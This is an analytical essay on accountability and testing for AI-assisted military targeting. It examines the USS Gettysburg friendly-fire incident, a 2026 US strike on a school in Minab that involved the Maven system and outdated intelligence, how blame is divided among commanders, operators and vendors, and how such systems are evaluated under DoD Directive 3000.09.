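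Gettysburg led the air defence of the carrier's strike group, which was under attack by Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen. Its crew had two main electronic ways to recognise friendly aircraft: a transponder query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. The most detailed account, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, reports that IFF had failed intermittently and that Link 16 had deteriorated in the preceding weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 also went down for about three hours that evening.

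The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the fighters were flying back, and that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault, which could explain a missing reply. They saw the fighters as unknown contacts.

Information had also failed to pass between units. The air-defence plan for the evening hadn't reached everyone involved, and Gettysburg's crew hadn't helped plan the attack on Yemen from which the fighters were returning. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to bring in its helicopter, and the coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the ship fired. TWZ adds that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, which left little time to discover such gaps.

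The investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup" within the watch team, the duty to challenge a superior's mistake until he responds. They concluded that watch crews across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That would have been hard, since the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. But for almost five minutes, the strike group's watch officer gave no order to hold fire, so a longer series of shots might not have been stopped either.

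The role of the software's suppliers is the least certain part of the story. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote before the investigation came out that the Navy's engineering command had delivered the software with faults it hadn't disclosed to the crew. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he says that three kinds of message could get stuck in the system: IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of an aircraft's radar emissions. He adds that one operator identified the fighter from its emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck.

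Eyer doesn't name his sources, and he evidently sympathizes with captains, but the Navy has since confirmed part of his account. According to TWZ, one Navy officer told reporters that the software problem involving IFF affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. These statements support Eyer's claim that the software contributed, but they don't establish that the suppliers knew about the faults beforehand and kept quiet.

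The investigators blamed the captain most heavily and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the ship's technology, a form of automation bias. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. The Navy redacted the names and punishments, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone above the captain was punished.

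### Who should answer

One common position is that the commander who approves a strike is responsible whatever tool produced the target. The argument runs:

1. The commander has the authority to refuse any strike.
2. A person who could have refused a strike and approved it is responsible for the result.
3. Using software to prepare the decision doesn't remove the authority to refuse.
4. The commander is therefore responsible, whatever the software did.

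Holding commanders responsible for strikes gives them a strong reason to ask hard questions and prevents them from blaming the machine. It also fits Palantir's position that people remain responsible for targets. But a commander's power to refuse a strike is only formal if the file looks sound, the fault lies in a database he can't inspect, and there is no time to ask for more information, and blaming him for that fault won't correct the database.

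A narrower version of the argument still holds despite this objection. The commander can be answerable for the result without being guilty of the upstream fault. Being answerable obliges him to explain the result, repair the process and accept the consequences for his post. After Kunduz, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan applied a similar principle when it recommended that each headquarters accept the risk that comes with its authority to approve, instead of keeping the authority and passing the risk to the units below.

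Without such a distinction, a human operator can become what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's argument depends on the claims that automation can leave the last person formally in charge but with little real influence, and that the public and investigators tend to blame the person nearest to the accident. If both are true, blame will often fall on someone who could have done little, and those who could correct the fault will have less reason to do so.

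Eyer describes something similar without using Elish's term. He writes that in the 2000s, staff at the Navy's surface-force headquarters spoke of "the sacrificial captain", whose public blame prevented awkward questions about everyone else.

But the last person sometimes has real control. If the Navy's investigators are right that the watch crews had enough information and time, Gettysburg's captain wasn't merely a crumple zone for faulty software. Kunduz fits Elish's idea even less well, because senior commanders treated equipment failures as a reason for milder penalties. The idea is therefore best used as a hypothesis to test. An investigator should ask what the person could see, how long they had and whether a competent colleague in the same position would have acted differently.

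If blame shouldn't stop with the operator, some of it may belong to the vendor. A vendor usually knows its product better than the customer does, so it can foresee some kinds of misuse, such as tired reviewers accepting a label without opening the page that shows its date. It can often prevent them easily by changing the display. On this view, anyone who can foresee a harm and easily prevent it should answer for failing to do so, and the vendor is responsible even if the manual told users to check the date.

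Vendors have a serious argument against answering for every misuse of their products. The armed forces supply many of the records, choose the settings and may keep the actual use secret, so a vendor may never learn how people work with its product. Almost any misuse is also foreseeable in some loose sense, and a company responsible for all of it might overwhelm users with warnings. US law gives military suppliers considerable protection for related reasons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

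The last of these conditions also suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility. A vendor should answer for its defaults, its displays and any known fault it failed to report, while the armed forces should answer for their own records and how they use the product. Some cases remain hard, such as a display that works well for ten targets an hour and badly for a hundred. The vendor could foresee that problem only if the customer had told it the expected pace.

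### Closing the gaps

Each dataset and model needs a named owner with the authority to correct it or take it out of use. Sharing the job between two offices can be worse than giving it to one. A single owner might skip a check 5% of the time. If two offices share the check and each skips it 30% of the time because it expects the other to do it, both will skip it 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. Military staff change jobs often, so the owner should hold a post that is always filled, and the software should raise an alert when the post is vacant. The UK's rules on military AI already name some roles of this kind.

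An owner can't correct a fault that nobody reports, so each transfer also needs written acceptance. The receiver records what they have taken over, which faults they know about and which checks they now have to do. On Gettysburg, a written note about the IFF fault would have changed how the new watch read its screens, provided the outgoing watch knew about the fault. People may sign such forms without reading them, so a better form would ask the incoming officer to describe, in their own words, any fault that could affect a decision to fire. A crew under attack may not have time for this at the end of a shift, so it should record faults as they appear.

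The military can sometimes remove a handoff altogether. After Kunduz, Votel said, it required crews to load no-strike data into aircraft in advance, so that a crew whose data link fails doesn't depend on someone at headquarters to look up the list. The stored copy can go out of date, so it may not include a hospital that opened yesterday. Crews need to see the date of their copy, and headquarters should still check the coordinates they send.

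Vendors should also notify users before updating a model. A useful notice lists the version number, the known faults and the change in performance under each set of conditions. Suppose an update to the detector in the earlier search of 10,000 buildings raises its detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false positive rate from 5% to 8%. The detector finds five more military buildings, but it also flags 792 harmless ones instead of 495, and its precision falls from about 15% to about 11%. Reviewers who hear only that the model "finds more targets" may trust it more even though it has become less precise, and they'll have about 50% more flags to check. Users need the right to refuse an update or return to the old version, though refusing one that repairs a dangerous fault is also risky.

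Logs help investigators establish where information stopped being passed on. A useful log records which version of the model was running, what each person's screen displayed and when, and what the person did next. It could show whether the report of the fighter's radar emissions reached the captain's console on Gettysburg, but not whether he read it. The Vincennes inquiry could compare testimony with the ship's data tapes, but investigators can't check a spoken warning this way if no system recorded it, so audio recordings matter too.

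A log that covers only the operator can itself create a moral crumple zone. It would show the second at which a reviewer clicked "approve", but not that a manager had left a record unchecked for six years or that an engineer had postponed a software fix. The same logging rules should therefore apply to database changes, decisions about known faults and vendor notices. Armed forces will have good reasons to keep much of this secret, but an investigator with the right clearance should be able to follow a target's file from the first photograph to the order to fire.

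## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still described the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

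The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its report by mid-October 2026, so most of what the public knows about the decisions behind it comes from officials who spoke anonymously. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by the Los Angeles Times, draws on interviews with officials who took part in the inquiry. CNN's July report on how commanders approved the target relied on three unnamed sources, and Aydogan (2026) summarised it in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The evidence about the site and the victims is stronger, because outsiders can check satellite images and lists of names.

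### A school beside a naval base

In satellite images from 2013, the school site and the IRGC base form a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's report. Commercial images that Bloomberg describes suggest that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

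The school had a public website, and Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of it. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian account that draws on Bloomberg's, reports that the school also appeared on Google Maps. A reviewer searching online could probably have identified it as a school in minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. That is hard to reconcile with the wall that had separated the school from the rest of the compound for about nine years, unless Cooper meant the old compound as a whole. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN describe a mistake about the building, not a deliberate attack on missiles inside it. According to a legal analysis in Just Security,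 the naval base was a lawful target, but the school building lost that status once it was separate and in civilian use.

Accounts of the timing also differ. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Witness and press accounts collected by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, put it between 11:16 and 11:20. The school had already announced it was closing, and many parents say they had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

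A teacher who survived told Iranian media that the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives a gap of about 40 minutes. An investigator would need to establish the actual gap, because 40 minutes might have given a commander time to stop the second missile.

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the US had hit the school, as Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a second CNN story from July. President Trump has instead suggested, without offering evidence, that Iran was to blame and that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

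### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182, partly because some count only students and others count everyone.

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 | Not given |
| UN investigators | At least 168 | Not given |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
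| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students |

The figure of 175 comes from Human Rights Watch (2026). The UN's figure comes from a Hindi report by the news outlet ABP Live. Reuters reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died.

The Airwars count is the most reliable minimum. Its researchers identified all 157 people by name, grouped them into families and found that all 123 children were 13 or younger. Airwars' upper estimate is 168, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The prosecutor's total is close to the minimum, although it includes a six-month-old foetus.

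State media probably reported 168 children dead because they mistook an early count of all the dead for a count of children. The prosecutor said his count replaced an earlier total of 168 dead, and some early reports also gave 168 as the total. If other outlets made the same mistake and then added 14 teachers, they counted some adults twice.

In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed the toll. Airwars' list removes most of that doubt, though many of the interviews it draws on appeared in Iranian media.

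### From an old entry to the first day's targets

Nobody updated the main military intelligence database after the walls went up, so it still listed the site as an IRGC facility. CNN traced the outdated intelligence to MIDB, the Defense Intelligence Agency's old database, and MARS, its successor, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

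Officials told Bloomberg that in 2019 an analyst logged remarks about the changes in a system not connected to the main database. CNN's source similarly describes a separate tool whose finding never reached the database or the people who chose the targets. The two accounts support each other only if they came from different people, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

The age of the imagery is less certain. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that didn't show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch were already visible in commercial pictures. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or too coarse, or showed the building but nobody recognised it as a school. CNN's sources say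 much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. They may mean the written entries, which would then predate the fence.

When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target is old, US intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer. The story also reports that Iran's navy had never been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on missiles, China and North Korea.

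Before the war, analysts started to refresh the records, but Aydogan reports that they began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. This order makes sense for finding targets, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but less sense for protecting civilians, because a barracks can become a school.

Then the planners ran short of time. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess and approve over 1,000 potential targets within days, according to the New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. CENTCOM gave high priority to the IRGC's naval division, which it wanted to cripple before Iran could respond.

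Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with the other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, which includes working out how each target serves the operation's objectives. Officials told Bloomberg that much of that work now took several minutes.

### The checks before launch

A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the crew that fires the weapon. But if the later reviewers judged the site by the same outdated entry, they were prone to the same error, and the extra reviews added little protection, as with the four reviewers in the earlier calculation.

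Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, and that it isn't clear why. This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission. How many staff believed this isn't public, and it isn't known whether any of them handled the Minab file.

Civilian-harm specialists might have provided a more independent check. The Biden administration built up teams of them after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the teams helped commanders make sure that targets were military, drew up no-strike lists and pointed out areas with many civilians. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of the staff, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

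Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was because of the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews weren't mandatory, but they had become routine.

It is also unclear whether anyone did the optional vetting of the target. Straight Arrow News writes that the old information "had not been fully re-vetted". This suggests that somebody vetted the site once, perhaps when it was still military, and didn't repeat the check. But the same article calls the central issue one of validation, which is a separate check. If analysts did vet the site in February, they must have missed or lacked the recent images. If they didn't, it may be because a plain listing of an IRGC facility doesn't suggest possible civilian use.

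### High confidence and bypassed warnings

Officials cited by Bloomberg said that confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage of review, according to The New Indian Express. CNN's three sources say that warnings in the targeting system marked some of the intelligence as years out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the three gave "expediency" as the commanders' reason. Sofokleous10 adds that a flagged site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

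Both accounts can be true, because a warning that a record is old doesn't mean its content is wrong. If 2% of sites change use each year, the invented rate used earlier, a ten-year-old entry still has about an 82% chance of being right (0.98¹⁰). An officer who approves such targets one at a time could feel fairly confident about each, but should expect about 90 mistakes in 500 approvals.

The people who were confident in the target may also never have seen the warning. If a senior officer clears a warning to get a site onto the list, and the software then removes that warning, the lawyers and the launch crew see only an approved IRGC facility and take the officer's approval as confirmation. It is not public whether the Minab warning stayed visible after the approval.

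If CNN's sources are right, at least one senior officer in the chain had reason to doubt the entry and a formal duty to respond. Their account describes a warning, an approval rule and a motive, which makes it more specific than the claim of high confidence, which has come through a second-hand summary. The best reading is that the reviewers were confident but should not have been.

The system's logs could confirm this by showing whether the Minab entry itself carried a warning, who cleared it and what that person reviewed beforehand. These details affect who is responsible, because a commander who saw a warning and dismissed it accepted a known risk rather than unknowingly relying on someone else's mistake.

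### The faults by kind

All but one of the four kinds of fault appear in the reporting.

| Kind of fault | At Minab | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The database listed a school as an IRGC facility | Satellite images, and officials speaking to several news organisations |
| Handoff | The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool | Unnamed officials, in Bloomberg and CNN |
| Handoff | CENTCOM staff expected a check from Maven that its maker says it never owed | Unnamed officials, and Palantir's statement |
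| Workflow | Commanders could approve a flagged target without a new check | CNN's three sources |
| Model | None reported | No public record of what Maven's models made of the site |

A model error remains possible. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images. If these included a recent picture of the school, a perfect model might have flagged that a playground didn't match the entry. No model could have detected the change from the old imagery and the old entry alone. Investigators could establish whether Maven had a recent picture by listing the inputs it held for those coordinates on 27 February.

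Correct data would almost certainly have prevented the strike, and so would a different process. The standard that a check must have been practicable is easy to meet here. According to Sofokleous10, images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the school's yard.

### Which failure mattered most

Some officials blame people and records. Semafor reported its sources' view under the headline *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and officials quoted in earlier coverage thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to Samaa TV. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

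The argument for this view is strong. The entry was wrong before Maven became central to US operations, and a planner using a paper file would have seen the same error. In 1999, an outdated address helped cause the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, with no AI involved. People ignored or misplaced the 2019 note, and people approved the target. According to the Oman Observer, Anthropic's Claude, the language model then in use with Maven, doesn't directly create targets.

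But this explains only where the error came from, not why the false entry led to deaths in 2026, after about nine years in the database. Most of the comments clearing the technology of blame also date from March, when the inquiry had barely begun, whereas the officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September had seen its results.

Those officials think overreliance on AI and the rush to finalise targets helped turn the old error into a strike. Maven let staff assemble a very long target list very quickly, and a longer list included more neglected entries. Staff could have used the time saved to check those entries, but some seem to have assumed the software had already done it.

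This argument is weak because it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of haste. Nobody can say whether commanders under the same orders would have rushed through a list typed by hand, or managed only 400 targets and picked the ones they knew best. In the second case, the school would probably have stayed off the list. AI's role is harder still to judge because, according to CNN, a system did identify old intelligence and people overrode it. News reports don't establish whether that system was part of Maven. If the warnings were in a separate database and didn't carry over, Maven's users could have assumed that a record without a warning had no known problems.

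The time pressure was at least partly a choice. Suppose checking a fixed site against a recent image and public maps takes two hours. A thousand sites would need 2,000 hours, or about 42 analysts working 12-hour days for four days. The Pentagon could probably have found that many analysts, or struck the unchecked buildings a week later. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, made a similar point to Bloomberg, according to NDTV. She distinguished targets planned in advance, in an operation launched by choice, from those that turn up in combat.

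The argument for treating the staff cuts as the decisive failure is that the missing reviewers would have had a reason to look at the evidence others neglected, because their job was to map the civilian surroundings of a target. Having more reviewers would also have allowed more time for each target. One person working four 12-hour days would have had under three minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while ten people would have had almost half an hour, which is enough to look at a map and a recent photograph.

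Even so, a team of ten could not have caught an error on a list that planners didn't show it, and the officials say leaving the group out was a decision separate from the cuts. They also told Bloomberg that such a review might not have raised questions about the site. Calling the cuts "decisive" is therefore an overstatement. They removed the check most likely to use different evidence, but commanders could have protected the school without that team by requiring a recent image before clearing a warning. If CNN's sources are right, that was the last clear chance to protect it, and it required no new technology and little extra staff.

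### An investigation without a published report

According to Bloomberg, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM.

The general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, according to Cohen. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". A US official later told CNN that the delay was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That is plausible, but the command that carried out the strike still controls when the findings are released.

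In the third stage of damage assessment, analysts usually review all the imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources say that this review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered it by early July. The US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace it, but one of the sources said that both could have happened at once. The sources also said that CENTCOM had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, which would keep the lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets.

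One anonymous source offered a political explanation for the missing assessment. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The source said senior leaders didn't want a repeat. This is one person's reading of other people's motives, so it deserves less weight than the fact that the assessment is missing.

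In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The law requires attackers to make feasible checks, though not to be right every time. The reported warnings are therefore legally important too, because a commander who receives a warning knows there is something left to verify.

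By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still going on and the timing was undecided. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would have little force while the Pentagon maintains that the work is unfinished. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

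### Changes since the strike

The most specific reported change is to Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir had built tools to "re-review underlying intelligence", look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the tools had already caught some anomalies.

CENTCOM has taken smaller steps on procedure. It refilled a few of the civilian-harm posts it had cut, according to ProPublica's reporting in Straight Arrow News, and in October it held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and foreign allies. Cooper has told Congress the command is working to improve in this area. These steps do not include a published rule requiring a recent image for a planned strike on a building.

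An automated re-check is reasonable because software can compare 1,000 entries with recent images and public maps far faster than people can, and without getting tired. But a report that it has caught "some anomalies" leaves out how many it missed and how many correct records it flagged, so the public can't tell whether the re-check works.

The tool's value also depends on whether reviewers keep checking targets themselves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers without the tool would catch half of the errors, leaving 25. If the tool catches 60% and reviewers still check just as carefully, using different evidence, 10 errors remain. If reviewers rely on the tool alone, 20 remain. If they rely solely on a tool that catches only 40%, 30 remain, more than the 25 left without a tool.

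To save the school, the new tools would have needed the analyst's note, a recent image or the school's website. Software that re-read only the old entry and the old imagery might have found no conflict between them. CENTCOM could test the tools by running them on the Minab file as it stood before the strike, mixed with ordinary files so that nobody adjusts the software to find this one mistake.

Another flag wouldn't help much if commanders can dismiss it for expediency. A better rule would keep a flagged building off the strike list until someone enters the date of a recent image and describes what it shows. The flag would stay visible to every later reviewer. The rule could exempt sites from which an attack is imminent.

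The tools also reopen the question of who is responsible for catching stale intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Before the strike, CENTCOM staff expected a check that Palantir says wasn't its job. Now that Palantir supplies one, more of them will rely on it, and the contract needs to specify which errors the check covers and who is responsible for those it misses.

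## Testing before and during use

Testers can measure whether Palantir's new re-check tools would catch another record like the Minab entry. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three types of Pentagon testing, each with a different purpose. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults in a design before production or deployment. In operational testing, government testers find out whether the system works in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon destroys its target. These categories suit tanks and missiles. For software such as Maven, it also matters which parts of the system testers include, because a fault can lie in a part they left out.

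### What each layer can catch

A dataset check compares labels or records with better evidence. Suppose testers draw 400 entries at random from a target database, check each site against recent images and find that 52 entries are out of date. About 13% of the whole database is probably out of date, give or take three percentage points. The agency can use this estimate to decide how much rechecking to fund, but the check doesn't test whether its software or reviewers would notice a bad entry.

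In a model test, testers run a model on thousands of images with known answers and count its mistakes. They can repeat the test cheaply, but it only reveals faults in the model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says technical measures of a system may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

To test the integrated system, testers connect the models, databases and screens and follow known items through them. They might enter a record from 2013 and check that its date reaches the reviewer's screen, or write a note in one tool and check whether it appears in the target's file. These tests can miss handoff errors, which often occur just outside the part of the system being tested. Such a test could have revealed that the analyst's 2019 note about Minab would never reach the main database, but only if the testers had included the analyst's tool.

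In an operational test, real analysts, lawyers and commanders work through a realistic list at a realistic pace. Testers can plant errors in the list without telling the participants. If they plant 30 outdated entries among 1,000 and the reviewers catch 24, the catch rate is 80%, though with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. Interviews afterwards could show whether staff had expected the software to catch outdated entries. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching, so the test may overstate how many errors they would catch in normal use.

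Monitoring continues after the system enters use. Staff can track how quickly reviewers close warnings and how often they overrule the software. They can also recheck a random sample of approved targets against new evidence. This monitoring is limited because many mistakes are never found, and others may be found only after people have died.

| Layer | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
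| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset check | Data: wrong labels, gaps, old records | Model, workflow and handoff faults |
| Model test | Model: mistakes on the kinds of input tested | Old records, workflow and handoff faults |
| System test | Handoffs between machines, and dates missing from screens | Tired or trusting users, and offices outside the test |
| Operational test | Workflow faults, and handoffs between the people taking part | Rare faults, and errors in real records if the test uses invented ones |
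| Monitoring | Changes in data, models and habits | Any fault whose results nobody checks |

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, used a simpler scheme. It distinguished single elements, such as a target detector, from independent systems, which combine several elements behind a fixed interface. Its third category was joint cognitive systems, in which people and software share the work and keep changing how they divide it, as a pilot and an aircraft do. The committee considered joint systems the hardest to test because the person is part of the system. It classed Project Maven as an independent system. That category was reasonable for a tool that labelled video, but it fits today's Maven poorly because users' beliefs about what the software checks affect which errors get through.

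The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its committee found that the Air Force hadn't yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in secret ones. It also concluded that the methods developed over 70 years of flight testing didn't transfer directly to software that learns from data.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system runs 300 times in a test and never fails. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

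(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a system's failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. This chance falls to about 0.05 when *np* is 3, so testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. That means about 300 trials for a rate of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. If one trial fails, the totals rise to about 470 and 4,700.

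Even low error rates matter when a system handles many targets. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the Iran war. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 13.

A computer can process 3,000 test images in minutes. If people must spend 15 minutes on each case, 3,000 cases take 750 hours, so operational tests can rarely include enough cases to show that a failure is acceptably rare. Testers partly get around this by planting many errors to measure how many reviewers catch, and by checking the dataset to estimate how common errors are in real records. If 2% of records are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 0.4% of approved targets will be wrong. This estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

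The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials. Video frames from one flight share the same weather and ground, so 3,000 frames from ten flights may be closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Ten trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 26%. The bound also applies to the average over the conditions tested. If 30 of 300 failure-free trials took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is about 10%.

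An enemy will choose conditions deliberately. A camouflage team will look for a pattern that fools the detector, and a random test sample may never contain it. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's developmental testing office, acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

### When an old result no longer applies

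Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, so a clean run is evidence only about the version that produced it. Testers don't always have to start again, though. They can run the old and new versions on the same fresh images and count how often they disagree:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of images on which the versions disagree.

Testers can estimate the highest likely failure rate of a new version by adding the old version's failure rate to the rate at which the two versions disagree. The new version can fail on an image only if the old version also failed there or the two gave different answers. Testers can count disagreements without knowing the right answers. If the old rate was below 1% and the versions disagree on 0.5% of images, the new rate is below about 1.5%. If they disagree on 8%, the old result is little help, and testers should look at the disputed images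 first.

The inequality holds only if the fresh images resemble those in the original test. A new theatre breaks that condition, a problem known as distribution shift, so error-free trials over desert cannot replace trials over jungle, however many there are. A new theatre also weakens tests of everything around the model, because a command in another region may use other databases, work with other allies and have fewer analysts. A workflow that caught most planted errors in one headquarters could therefore miss them in the next. A few hundred local trials, including some with planted errors, would be a sensible minimum before anyone relies on the old result.

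### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and any later changes to them, must go through realistic developmental and operational testing. Trained operators must be able to understand their displays readily. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that approval, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other objects.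 Patriot's automatic mode probably fits this exemption. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals.

Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials must also confirm that monitoring can detect changes in its environment, data inputs and use that might cause failures. That requirement would be appropriate for a target database full of ageing records.

Whether the directive applies to decision-support systems such as Maven depends on how broadly the term "weapon system" is read. The directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, but it counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank the selected ones, and Maven performs similar functions. Under a broad reading, Maven and a Tomahawk missile would form a single weapon system, while under a narrow one Maven would be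 a separate program that fires nothing and has many other uses.

The narrow reading fits the text better because the definition describes what a weapon system does, not every program that supplies it with targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* indirectly supports this reading. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. Such a definition could impose weapons rules on software for weather forecasting and fuel planning. Limiting it to software that nominates, ranks or clears targets would avoid most of this problem.

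Even under a broader directive, the Minab strike might not count as the kind of failure the safeguards are meant to prevent. They concern "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. According to the officials who described the inquiry, commanders meant to hit the building but were wrong about what it was. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a lawyer could argue either way. A revision could settle this by mentioning mistaken beliefs about a target.

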